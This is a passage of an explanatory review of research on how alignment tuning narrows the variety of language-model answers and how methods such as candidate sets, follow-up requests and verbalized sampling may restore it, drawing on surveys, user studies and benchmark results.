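In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested whether ten open models could imitate a population of people with different mental associations. In one task, people had chosen the colour they most associated with a word such as "chalk" from 88 options. They did this twice for each word, so the researchers could separate differences between people from one person's inconsistency. The researchers simulated individuals by varying the temperature or the text before the question. Models trained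 with RLHF, or a similar process with AI raters, produced populations at least as uniform as those of their untuned or instruction-tuned counterparts, except for Google's Gemma models when temperature supplied the variation. No model matched the human population on colours, with or without preference tuning, so preference tuning explains only part of the gap. This is indirect evidence about candidate sets, because choosing a colour is very different from writing a condolence note.

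### Favourites that exist before tuning

A base model may already strongly favour certain answers in ways that ordinary comparisons don't reveal. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave the 100 open-ended requests used by Jiang and colleagues to OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models from each stage after the base model. For most requests, the answers already had an average similarity above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages raised it only modestly.

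The researchers then tested whether fine-tuning had created the preferred images. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The tuned model still had a preferred image for every topic except hope, where its metaphors were more varied. The researchers had kept these images out of the fine-tuning examples, so the model can't have copied them from there.

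Next, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the model's new metaphors. An image that had ranked sixth appeared in only 1 to 12 per cent. When the added metaphors compared the topics to food, such as time to a sandwich, the model never used the comparison and mostly kept its old favourite. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but can't introduce one. However, in their follow-up, the model learned an implausible metaphor about time from five to seven copies, which weakens the claim that fine-tuning can't introduce a preference.

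A prompt alone could also bring out the favourite metaphors in base models, which had not been tuned on preferences. When a base model completed "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", it produced varied images, from a rubber band to a worm. When the same text began with "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama 3.1's base model compared time to a river in 87 per cent of completions, while the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent. The effect was weaker for hope, where the most common image accounted for about a third of each model's metaphors.

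A base model's answers can therefore be varied in one context and narrow in another. A friendly opening makes the continuation resemble an assistant's reply, for which some answers are much more likely than others. Tuning makes this the normal context for every request. On this account, Liu is right that the aligned model is much less varied than the base model in ordinary use, and Fortier and colleagues are right that much of the narrowness was already present in the base model. Part of the gap in any comparison of the two models could come from how the researcher prompted the base model.

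It is unclear how far this account extends beyond metaphors. The experiments on base models and on added examples all used the same five topics, and the fine-tuning experiments used only one base model. Fortier and colleagues didn't examine the pretraining data directly. Pretraining data can include chatbot conversations, which might teach a base model an assistant's habits before any tuning begins. Tuning also didn't always preserve the favourite image, which for some topics differed among the base model, the researchers' fine-tuned version and Meta's own aligned version.

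The disagreement affects which remedies could work for users. If tuning had erased the alternatives, only new training could bring them back. But if it mainly moved the model into a context where one answer dominates, a different prompt might still produce the others. Verbalized sampling, the prompting method that Zhang and colleagues' paper is named after, is based on this idea.

### Whether a base model's variety is usable

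A developer could try to restore variety by offering users the base model, but many of its different answers wouldn't be worth choosing. In the OLMo 3 study, some of the base model's extra variety consisted of mistakes. It solved grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt 56 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for Think.

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of usable variety from the loss of wrong answers by measuring diversity again among correct responses only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent of the loss persisted among correct responses, so tuning had removed mostly usable variety. On short programming problems, the figure was 38 per cent, and most of the loss came from tuned models writing fewer wrong programs. The same fall in a diversity score can therefore mean a serious loss of choice on one task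 and mainly an improvement in accuracy on another.

Sixteen stories from OLMo 3's base model were as varied as about 6.9 completely different stories, while sixteen from the tuned models were only as varied as about 2.6. But a GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. If the quality of both models' stories is normally distributed with the same spread, a 97 per cent win rate means that the tuned stories are better by about 2.7 standard deviations on average. The best of four independent stories from the base model would, on average, be only about 1.03 standard deviations better than its typical story, so a reader who shared the judge's taste would usually do better with a single tuned story.

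That judge is an aligned model and may overrate polished, conventional stories, so human readers might find the gap smaller. The gap would have to be much smaller for the base model's variety to make up for it. RL-Zero doesn't easily solve the problem either, because it kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories but beat the base model only about half the time.

Counting only good responses can even reverse the diversity ranking. Fortier and colleagues cite work by Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-tuned models can be more diverse than base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning when quality is taken into account. For example, a base model might give nine different answers in ten responses, only two of them usable, while an aligned model gives three, all usable. The aligned model's answers are less varied, but its user has three usable answers to choose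 from instead of two.

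## What people choose when the options differ

Varied answers are useful to a population only if its members want different ones. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether people do with 15,000 adults, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants and matched each sample to the country's population on age, gender, education and region.

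### Four answers to an everyday request

The researchers put together 60 requests of the kind people bring to chatbots, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and one for a funny wedding toast to a groom the speaker used to date. Each participant saw a random 20 of these requests. Every request came with four answers of two or three sentences, and the participant picked the one they liked best.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote all four answers. One was its default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked it for answers that reflected different values, then kept one from each end of a scale and one balanced answer. They favoured sets in which the answers seemed equally plausible. Since the same model wrote every answer at about the same length, people were mostly choosing between different content, with little difference in writing quality.

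About 70 per cent of the sets varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which prioritise economic and physical security and are associated with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, environmental protection and a say in public decisions.

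A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average over their choices. In all five countries, most scores were near the balanced midpoint, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The countries looked similar, so most of the variation was between people in the same country.

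Some of that variation is chance. The scores exclude every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61 per cent of the time. If the requests were split equally between the two dimensions, an average American's score on each rests on only about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the three remaining answers would score away from the midpoint about three times in four. People may also have chosen for reasons unrelated to values, such as tone or practical detail, and they were judging answers to other people's requests.

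### What the 41 per cent measures

Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and sampled 20 answers to each at a temperature of 1. They used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced answer that people had seen and judge which was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive. They ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. On answers the researchers had labelled themselves, GPT-4o was right 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

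In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. The researchers found that 41 per cent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The other 59 per cent were more traditional than every model, more concerned with survival values than every model, or both. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

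Chatbots may suit more than 41 per cent of people. A model's score averages many more answers than a person's does, so people's scores would scatter more widely even if their underlying preferences were the same. The judge also seldom declared a tie, so an answer only slightly more secular than the balanced one could score a full point. Finally, the calculation excludes the occasions on which people liked the default answer best, when an ordinary model answer was what they wanted. Zhang and colleagues excluded these because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive and would have given one end of the scale two answers.

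The default choices are more informative about the value of a menu:

| Country | Chose the default answer | Chose one of the other three | Extra answers shown per non-default choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 39% | 7.7 |
| Italy | 53% | 47% | 6.4 |
| France | 51% | 49% | 6.1 |
| Brazil | 45% | 55% | 5.5 |
| India | 35% | 65% | 4.6 |

The last column divides the three additional answers by the share of choices that went to one of them. Americans had to look at nearly eight extra answers for each time they preferred one to the default. That is little extra reading when an answer is two sentences long. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much better the preferred answer was, which the survey didn't measure. The improvement could matter far more to someone preparing for a hard conversation with their mother than to someone who wants a headline for a blog post about Miami.

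These figures also come from sets of responses that the researchers deliberately varied. Four independent samples from one model seldom include a traditional answer, so pressing the regenerate button three times would give people fewer reasons to choose something other than the default.

### Twenty-five opinions on each pair

People disagree about answers even when the answers weren't written to express different values. In the Artificial Hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues collected ten pairs of model answers to each of 50 open-ended requests. 25 people judged each pair, giving 12,500 judgements, and could mark a strong or weak preference for either answer. In a separate task, 25 people rated each of 15 answers per request from 1 to 5.

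The researchers measured disagreement by Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of annotators who gave the $i$-th label. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same label and one bit when people split evenly between two. It was towards the high end for most pairs, and for some of them the annotators spread almost evenly over all the possible labels.

Entropy can be high even when people agree on which answer is better. If strong and weak preferences count as separate labels, 13 people who strongly prefer the first answer and 12 who weakly prefer it produce an entropy of about one bit, although all 25 chose the same answer. To pick out contested pairs, Jiang and colleagues also used a more direct measure, which is one minus the share of people who prefer the more popular answer, with ties counting as half. If 13 people prefer the first answer, 10 prefer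 the second and 2 see no difference, disagreement is 44 per cent. Some of this disagreement may be inconsistency, since the same person might judge a pair differently a second time.

Instead of offering users several answers, a developer might generate many and have a program pick the best. Jiang and colleagues compared people's average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four automated judges. The scores correlated less strongly with human ratings when answers were similar in quality or when annotators disagreed about them. Some of this drop is expected, because any correlation weakens when the answers being compared are nearly equal. Even so, automatic selection is least reliable for requests where the choice is a matter of taste.

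### Why different tastes don't prove the need for a menu

The survey results support personalisation as strongly as they support candidate sets. Suppose half of a model's users always want a condolence note that mentions faith, and the other half never do. Even with users this divided, a model that remembered each user's preference could give everyone the right note the first time, while showing everyone both notes would make each user read one they didn't want.

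Offering several responses has an advantage when the model can't know the user's preference in advance, for example because the user is new, wants something different this time, or won't know what they want until they see it. The finding that people differ doesn't establish any of these conditions. The survey also required everyone to choose, so it can't show how many people would have asked for four answers or read past the first one.

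The most direct test would show people sets of answers equal in number and quality, and vary only how much the answers within a set differ. No such experiment appears to have been published with answers as long as a chatbot's. The gap extends beyond text. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to how the presentation of several AI outputs affects which one people select.

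### Three suggested replies

The closest experiments are older and concern the short replies that email and messaging programs suggest. *Smart Reply* (2016) describes Google's system for email, which always offered three suggestions from a fixed collection. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the ten highest-scoring replies were all ways of saying yes. Google therefore grouped replies by intent and allowed only one from each group. If the suggestions included a yes but no refusal, the system replaced the third with a refusal.

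When Google switched these rules off and showed the three highest-scoring replies, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5 per cent in relative terms, for example from 100 suggestions used per 1,000 emails to about 92. The test didn't hold quality fixed, but the varied set was probably lower in quality, because the rules sometimes replaced a reply with one that the model considered less likely.

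*Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi, 2019) describes a similar test that Microsoft ran on Skype. The researchers wanted to replace sets such as "Sure", "No problem!" and "Ok" with sets such as "Sure", "Sorry I can't" and "What time?". Their system generated many slightly different estimates of a reply's purpose and ranked the candidate replies by how often an estimate led to them. Human judges examined three suggestions for each of 2,000 messages. The share of sets with at least two similar replies fell from 31.7 to 19.9 per cent, while the rate of unsuitable replies barely changed, from 7.8 to 8.0 per cent. In live use, the click rate rose by 5 per cent.

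This comes close to varying only how much the replies differ, while keeping their number and quality fixed. Increasing the differences further seems to lower quality. When Deb and colleagues applied a more forceful method to the old system, similar replies fell to 13 per cent of sets, but unsuitable ones rose to 14 per cent.

Variety did better in both experiments, but the conditions suited it unusually well. Someone who receives a lunch invitation knows whether they can go and the program doesn't, so offering both a yes and a no covers most of what the person might want. They can also read all three replies in about a second. Four versions of a cover letter take several minutes to compare, and the user may have no clear reason to prefer one. A click also shows only that a reply was good enough to send, not that the person was glad to have the choice.

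### How many options to show

Adding a second option may matter more than adding any later one. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, had 274 people supervise simulated delivery drones. When a drone had a problem, the screen listed six actions, and a simulated AI system left one, two, four or all six selectable. People with one selectable action felt less autonomous than everyone else, and the gap grew over the session. They also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. Autonomy, accuracy and decision time did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six actions.

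Participants who were allowed only one action made the best decisions, because in the scored rounds that action was always the right one. Having a right answer makes the task more like an arithmetic question than a request for a condolence note. Participants could also see the greyed-out actions they weren't allowed to take. A chatbot user who receives one answer doesn't see the alternatives and may not feel restricted.

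Large sets also have drawbacks. In *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024) showed 240 students pictures of between 4 and 24 mugs and asked which they liked best. The students' confusion and their sense of having too many options both grew with the size of the set. Satisfaction was highest with 12 mugs, and significantly lower with 4 or 24. But they measured satisfaction only by asking whether the student would buy their first choice, and the answer may reflect confidence in the ranking more than pleasure in the mug.

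The peak at 12 can't apply to text, because a person takes in a mug at a glance, whereas twelve 300-word answers take about a quarter of an hour to read. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) found that designers judged generated designs less well when they saw many at once. It recommends limiting the number shown and mentions seven as a rough guide from research on working memory.

Unlike the drone, mug and design experiments, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) used language-model text. It found that displaying several responses had no statistically significant effect on how trustworthy, reliable or humanlike people considered the system. Some participants commented that they checked the responses against one another, though agreement is weak evidence when one model wrote every response. Another participant thought the system was more knowledgeable because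 its responses disagreed.

### Finding out what one wants

Some people need to see options before they can form a preference. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on this idea. A user might ask for an essay with "a unique tone" but be unable to say which tone, so asking a clarifying question does not help. Seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant may help them realize that they want something personal but restrained. The method rewards a model for responses that help a simulated user work out such preferences, which means offering options while the request is vague and settling on one draft once it is clear.

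The researchers then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One was the ordinary version, another was instructed to help users explore, and the third had received the new training.

| Version | Rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% |
| With instructions to explore | 72% |
| With the new training | 84% |

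If each group had 25 people, these percentages correspond to 20, 18 and 21 people, so the trained model beat the ordinary one by one person on this measure. Its users also rated their finished writing higher. But the training changed when the model offered options, how long its responses were and how readily it moved on to a finished draft, so the study can't isolate the effect of the options.

The participants' comments are more revealing than the scores. People who used the ordinary version complained that it repeated itself and produced generic text. One person wrote that the instructed version's options "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", though others felt it wasted time before starting. Some users of the trained version called its options "overwhelming" and "a bit standardised", which suggests that a set can be too much to read and still too uniform to be useful.

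### People who already compare answers

Some people gather answers from several models without being asked to by researchers. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMartini*, surveyed 383 people with an average age of 24, and 93 per cent said they used at least two models side by side. The researchers then built a website that could send a request to DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Doubao and Gemini, and 19 people used it for a week. They consulted 3.26 models per request on average, and all four for 58.5 per cent of requests. Ordinary users would probably consult fewer, because the website put the four models next to each other, and participants had to submit at least 70 requests and earned more if they contributed more data.

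Participants thought one or two models were enough to confirm the answer to a factual question, but preferred to see more for creative or subjective tasks. Asked for a number, 12 of the 19 said three to five models were sufficient. They also valued considerations or information they hadn't expected, which near-duplicate answers can't provide.

Many of these users skimmed and compared the answers, then combined parts of them, such as a paragraph from one and a table from another. The simple calculation of what options are worth assumed that the user keeps only the best answer, so it underestimates the value of a varied set to someone who merges answers. It also leaves out the work of merging. Shi and colleagues built a tool that lines up matching passages and highlights what only one model wrote. With it, 18 people finished their tasks faster and with less mental effort than when they switched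 between browser tabs.

A second model may also help writers in ways other than giving them a choice between finished answers. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), people wrote essays alone, with one model, or with two models in complementary roles. Essays written with one or two models were better than those written alone. Ideas were slightly more similar across writers who used one model than across those who wrote alone (average similarity 0.748 versus 0.735), but essays written with two models didn't show this increase. The similarity scores compare ideas across writers, so they don't show that any individual had better options.

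Other people revise the answer they have instead of choosing among several. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two experiments, with 200 people writing short stories and 400 writing pitches for a digital camera. Half of the participants in each experiment had to consult an AI assistant at least once. Among those, 91 per cent of the story writers and 83 per cent of the pitch writers asked for at least one complete draft, but they rarely submitted it unchanged. They edited it themselves or made more specific requests to the assistant. In the story experiment, requests for edits were more common than requests for drafts.

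Editing made the texts much more varied than the assistant's drafts. The variety increased further when the researchers paid for originality, but this effect was statistically significant only for the pitches. By most measures, the edited texts were still more alike than those of people who wrote alone. For a user who mostly likes a draft, fixing two sentences may be quicker than reading three alternatives. But editing works best on faults the writer can see, and a person who starts with the plot the model produces most often may never think of one they would have liked better.

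## Asking for several answers in one conversation: lists, follow-up requests and verbalized sampling

In joint generation, the model can avoid repeating its earlier answers, which it can't do when the samples are independent. The invented model gives five answers with probabilities of 80, 10, 5, 3 and 2 per cent, so four independent samples include the rarest answer only 8 per cent of the time. If the model never repeats an answer but otherwise keeps the same proportions, then once it has given the most likely answer, the other four have probabilities of 50, 25, 15 and 10 per cent. A set of four answers then includes the rarest one about half the time.

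Joint generation can therefore help a user find an uncommon answer, because such an answer becomes more likely once the common ones have been given. But the model has to judge what counts as different. It could respond to a request for a different story by changing only the characters' names, and the models that took turns writing stories mostly produced similar ones even when they were given every earlier story.

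### Asking again with the earlier answers in view

On NoveltyBench's 100 curated prompts, Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of getting eight answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. The first two were resampling the same prompt and paraphrasing it each time. The third added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, that told the model to strive for a novel answer for each user. The fourth kept all the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one.

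Paraphrasing and the system prompt helped only slightly. With the earlier answers in context, all three models roughly matched the variety of the eight researchers' answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro beat the researchers on utility, the score that also takes quality into account.

The system prompt probably failed because it didn't specify which answers to avoid. Every sample starts from the same instruction, so the most likely "novel" answer keeps coming back, much as durian and rambutan did in the one-word census in response to requests for an unusual fruit.

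The match with the researchers is less impressive than it sounds, because a model told to avoid its earlier answers should not repeat any. The eight researchers gave one answer each, and two of them named Maryam Mirzakhani as a winner of the Fields Medal, while two rolled a 20 on the imaginary die. For the die, avoiding repeats is a mistake, since eight rolls of a fair 20-sided die contain a repeat about 80 per cent of the time.

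Zhang and colleagues call follow-up requests cumbersome and would prefer models whose answers vary without them. A regenerate button could spare the user the extra work by sending the rejected answer back to the model with a request for a different one, instead of sampling again from the same prompt.

### Several solutions to one problem

Follow-up requests and lists also help when a problem has only one right answer but a user might want another method of reaching it. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) gave grade-school word problems to five versions of the small open model Qwen3. They sampled solutions independently, asked for a list of different solutions in one reply, or asked for one new solution at a time while showing the model its earlier ones.

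A second model reduced each solution to its arithmetic steps, such as 9 × 2 = 18. The diversity score is the number of different steps in a set divided by the total number of steps. The table gives this score, with the average accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Independent samples | List | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33% (91%) | 56% (90%) | 60% (87%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% (91%) | 64% (90%) | 80% (91%) |
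| Qwen3-14B | 32% (94%) | 57% (92%) | 59% (73%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48% (92%) | 61% (90%) | 56% (89%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 31% (89%) | 65% (73%) | 62% (87%) |

Joint generation scored higher for every model, but the scores for lists are inflated. The list prompt didn't specify how many solutions to write, and the models wrote only 2.3 to 3.9 usable ones on average, compared with 4.2 to 5 for the other two methods. Smaller sets have less room for repetition. If no step repeats within a solution, two identical solutions would score 50 per cent, while five would score 20 per cent.

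When Qwen3-8B wrote one solution at a time, it more than doubled the share of different steps compared with independent sampling and lost no accuracy. It also produced more usable solutions, so set size can't explain the result. In two other cases accuracy fell to 73 per cent. Troshin and colleagues attribute part of the losses to solutions that their software couldn't read, but a pupil who gets a new method with a wrong answer is worse off than one who gets the same correct method twice.

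### Verbalized sampling, from the prompt to the screen

In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model to write several responses and state a probability for each. The ready-made version is a system prompt, so the user's own request stays the same. The prompt contains instructions to write five possible responses to every request, put each in its own tags with its probability, and sample them at random from the full distribution. In an alternative wording, the responses are to come from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10.

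In one of the examples in *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues asked for a joke about cars. Five direct requests produced the same joke five times: the car got a flat tyre because it ran over a fork in the road. With verbalized sampling, the model writes several jokes in one reply, each with its number. Software can then split the reply at the tags, remove the numbers and show the user these:

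- a car applies for a job because it wants to drive its career forward
- a Jedi drives a Toy-Yoda
- a sheep drives a Lamb-orghini
- a car leaves a bicycle that was "two-tired to commit"
- a car goes to an art museum to see the "drive-by" paintings.

Someone who has read one of these jokes would get something new from most of the others, although the Jedi and sheep jokes share a formula. But all five are puns, so a user who dislikes puns still has nothing to choose. Another example, about fairy tales, shows that variety doesn't guarantee quality. Two of its five jokes have Snow White leaving her prince, and one of those has a garbled punchline.

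The difference is larger in a longer text. Three stories produced by direct prompting from the opening "Without a goodbye" all continue with a woman called Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, a friend announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia in one story, the last star in the universe goes out in another, and a DJ collapses behind his turntables in a third. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method produces such varied stories.

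The researchers also tested two variants. In one, they told the model to reason step by step before writing the five responses. In the other, they continued the conversation by asking for five more responses with probabilities, so the model could see the earlier batches.

### Why a distribution might be better than a list

Zhang and colleagues argue that the effect of collapse depends on the kind of prompt. They imagine an aligned model so collapsed that it always gives the most likely response to a prompt. A user who asks this model for a joke always gets the same one. If the user asks for five jokes, the list is always the same, but a program that picks one at random from it gives each joke a 20 per cent chance.

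If they ask for five jokes with probabilities, the list is again always the same, but the program can now use the probabilities to choose a joke. It might pick a common joke 60 per cent of the time and a rare one 5 per cent of the time. If the list contained every possible response and its probabilities equalled the base model's, these draws would reproduce the base model's distribution. If each listed probability were wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, each response's chance of selection would be wrong by at most $\varepsilon$.

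This shows that asking for a distribution could recover the base model's variety, but not that a real model will give the right probabilities. A list of five stories also leaves out almost all possible stories.

The argument also matters more to a program that must pick one response than to a person choosing among them. A user who reads all five jokes doesn't draw one at random, so the probabilities don't affect which jokes they can choose. For this user, verbalized sampling is better than a plain list only if asking for probabilities makes the model write different jokes.

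The main test of the stated probabilities has the same limitation. The researchers asked models to name every US state with its probability, and compared the results with how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a collection of roughly 900 million web documents. The KL divergence between the stated probabilities and the RedPajama frequencies was 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. A plain list, which treats all states as equally likely, scored 0.44, and repeated direct requests scored about 15 or 16 because they kept producing a few states such as California and Texas.

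The stated numbers therefore reflect which states people write about most. The model could produce such numbers from its general knowledge that California is large and famous, without access to the probabilities it learned in pretraining. A user who wants a choice of states gets the same 50 names from either list.

### More varied poems, stories and jokes

The creative-writing experiments used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and every method produced 30 responses per prompt. Lists and verbalized sampling produced five responses per reply. The diversity score is the average embedding distance, as a percentage. The scores are averaged over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025 or earlier.

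| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 11.4 | 22.3 | 30.0 |
| Follow-up requests | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Plain list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 57.5 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Verbalized sampling with reasoning first | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. Most of the improvement came from asking for several responses at once, since asking for a plain list produced about 60 per cent of the gain for stories, 65 per cent for poems and 85 per cent for jokes.

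Follow-up requests did worse than lists on poems and stories, although they had been the best method on NoveltyBench. The wording may be part of the reason, since the requests in NoveltyBench were explicitly for a different answer, while the example prompt here is only for "another joke".

The scores don't directly measure the variety within a single reply. Thirty responses form 435 pairs, and with five responses per reply, only 60 of those pairs come from the same reply. If the average covers all the pairs, it depends mostly on how much separate replies differ. A list of five may therefore be more varied than the score indicates, and the advantage of verbalized sampling within a single reply could be larger or smaller than in the table.

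Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the quality of the responses. The average score for poems hardly changed, from 61.9 out of 100 with direct requests to 61.0 with verbalized sampling. For stories it fell from 59.7 to 56.5, which is about what a plain list scored. Some weaker models lost more, such as Llama 3.1 70B, whose poems dropped from 48.7 to 41.5. DeepSeek-R1's poems improved.

People also noticed the added variety. Ninety annotators, 30 for each kind of writing, rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

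| Task | Direct requests | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

According to the paper's summary, verbalized sampling improved human evaluation scores by 25.7 per cent. This figure matches only the result for poems, and the people rated how much the responses differed, not how good they were. On the same scale, the gain over direct requests was 12 per cent for stories and 64 per cent for jokes. The story ratings are the best evidence that the method adds something to asking for a list, because for stories a list barely improved on direct requests. These ratings come from one model, DeepSeek-R1, and ten topics.

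### What the gains imply about tuning

After DPO, Tulu 3 70B's poems kept only about a quarter of the base model's diversity with direct requests, but 66.8 per cent with verbalized sampling.

This supports the idea that a tuned model can still produce many alternatives when prompted differently. It doesn't show that the prompt recovers two thirds of the base model's alternatives. The base model's score comes from poems written separately, while a model writing five poems together can make each one unlike the others. Two sets can also have similar diversity scores but contain quite different poems.

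Zhang and colleagues also found that diversity increased 1.5 to 2 times as much in more capable models as in smaller ones. They based this on two pairs of models, GPT-4.1 with its mini version and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Flash. For poems, the basic prompt raised GPT-4.1's score by 4.6 points and GPT-4.1 mini's by 6.4, so the larger models' average advantage with this prompt came entirely from Gemini. When the prompt also asked for reasoning, both larger models gained more than twice as much as their smaller versions. A capable model may need to plan before it can make good use of the instruction.

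### Whether the probabilities do the work

Verbalized sampling is easier to compare with plain lists on questions that have many short, correct answers. Zhang and colleagues used 40 such questions, each with at least 20 valid answers, and drew 100 responses per question in batches of 20. Direct requests produced 10 per cent of the valid answers on average. Plain lists produced 64 per cent and verbalized sampling 67 per cent, or 71 per cent when the model could see its earlier batches. Stating the probabilities therefore accounts for about a twentieth of the basic version of verbalized sampling's gain over direct requests.

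A separate comparison found less benefit still. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asked Llama 8B and GPT-4o for all the answers they could think of, with or without probabilities. They put the instruction either in the user's request or in a system prompt like the original one for verbalized sampling. They added up the quality of the distinct answers and expressed it as a percentage of the highest possible total. These are the scores after 50 answers:

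| Model and place of the instruction | Closed questions, plain list | Closed questions, with probabilities | Open questions, plain list | Open questions, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user's request | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 72.0 | 79.2 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, user's request | 89.8 | 84.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 68.1 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

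The closed questions have a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, and the open ones are NoveltyBench's curated prompts. Adding probabilities clearly helped in one case, Llama 8B on closed questions with a system prompt. It clearly hurt with GPT-4o when the instruction was in the user's request. A plain request to list every answer also beat the original style of verbalized sampling for both models and both kinds of question.

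The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that most of the added variety comes from asking for a list. Liu and colleagues tested only two older models and asked for as many answers as possible, whereas the creative-writing experiments asked for five at a time. Asking for probabilities may still help with short sets of stories or poems, where the original study found its clearest advantage over lists, but a user who wants short answers can leave them out with little loss.

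Other results also suggest that the numbers work mainly as a cue. Zhang and colleagues replaced the probability with a percentage, a confidence score or one of several technical measures of likelihood, and no format was consistently better. Lowering the probability threshold generally made creative responses more diverse. But a 200-token story whose tokens each had a probability of 90 per cent would have a total probability of less than one in a billion, far below any threshold they used. The model therefore can't be selecting exact texts by their real probabilities. The instruction probably works more like a request for unusual responses, with a threshold the user can lower to ask for more unusual ones.

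For factual lists, lowering the probability threshold tended to reduce accuracy, and below 0.01 the models often returned nothing. When the task is to name US states, there are only 50 correct answers, so the model soon runs out of ones it can give a low probability.

### What a stated probability means

Existing measurements don't support reading a stated probability as how often the model would give that answer when asked directly. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), one request for a distribution over travel destinations produced 34 or 35 places, with as much variety as about 16 to 19 equally likely ones. When the researchers repeatedly asked for a single destination, the model named very few different ones. They conclude that the stated distribution reflects the model's beliefs and the single choice its best guess, but the gap between the two doesn't establish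 that the stated beliefs are accurate. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) also cites work in which stated probabilities differed from the choices models made.

On factual questions, the number could instead mean the chance that an answer is correct, but the evidence on its accuracy is mixed. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4's stated probabilities were more accurate on two sets of questions when it gave four candidates instead of one, but less accurate on a third. It also cites a study in which the confidences for several candidates often added up to more than 1, which probabilities can't do if only one candidate can be right.

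For a condolence note, neither meaning helps the user choose. A note marked 0.05 may be less typical than one marked 0.40, but that doesn't make it worse, and it might be exactly what the family needs. A product that uses verbalized sampling would do better to hide the numbers, since people could mistake them for quality ratings.

### Accuracy and refusals

Asking for varied answers could make a model less accurate or less careful, so Zhang and colleagues tested both. On 300 factual questions, the first or most probable answer was correct 31.0 per cent of the time with direct requests and 32.9 per cent with verbalized sampling. At least one of five answers was correct for 43.0 and 44.8 per cent of questions, respectively.

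The method didn't make the top answer worse, but all five answers were wrong for more than half of the questions. When the five included a correct answer, the user still had to recognise it.

Six models also received 353 harmful requests. They refused 98.2 per cent when asked directly, 97.2 per cent when asked for a plain list and 97.5 per cent with basic verbalized sampling. The difference between direct requests and verbalized sampling is about three requests per model. The responses to one harmful request were still refusals but differed in wording and reasoning.

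### Longer lists contain shorter and weaker answers

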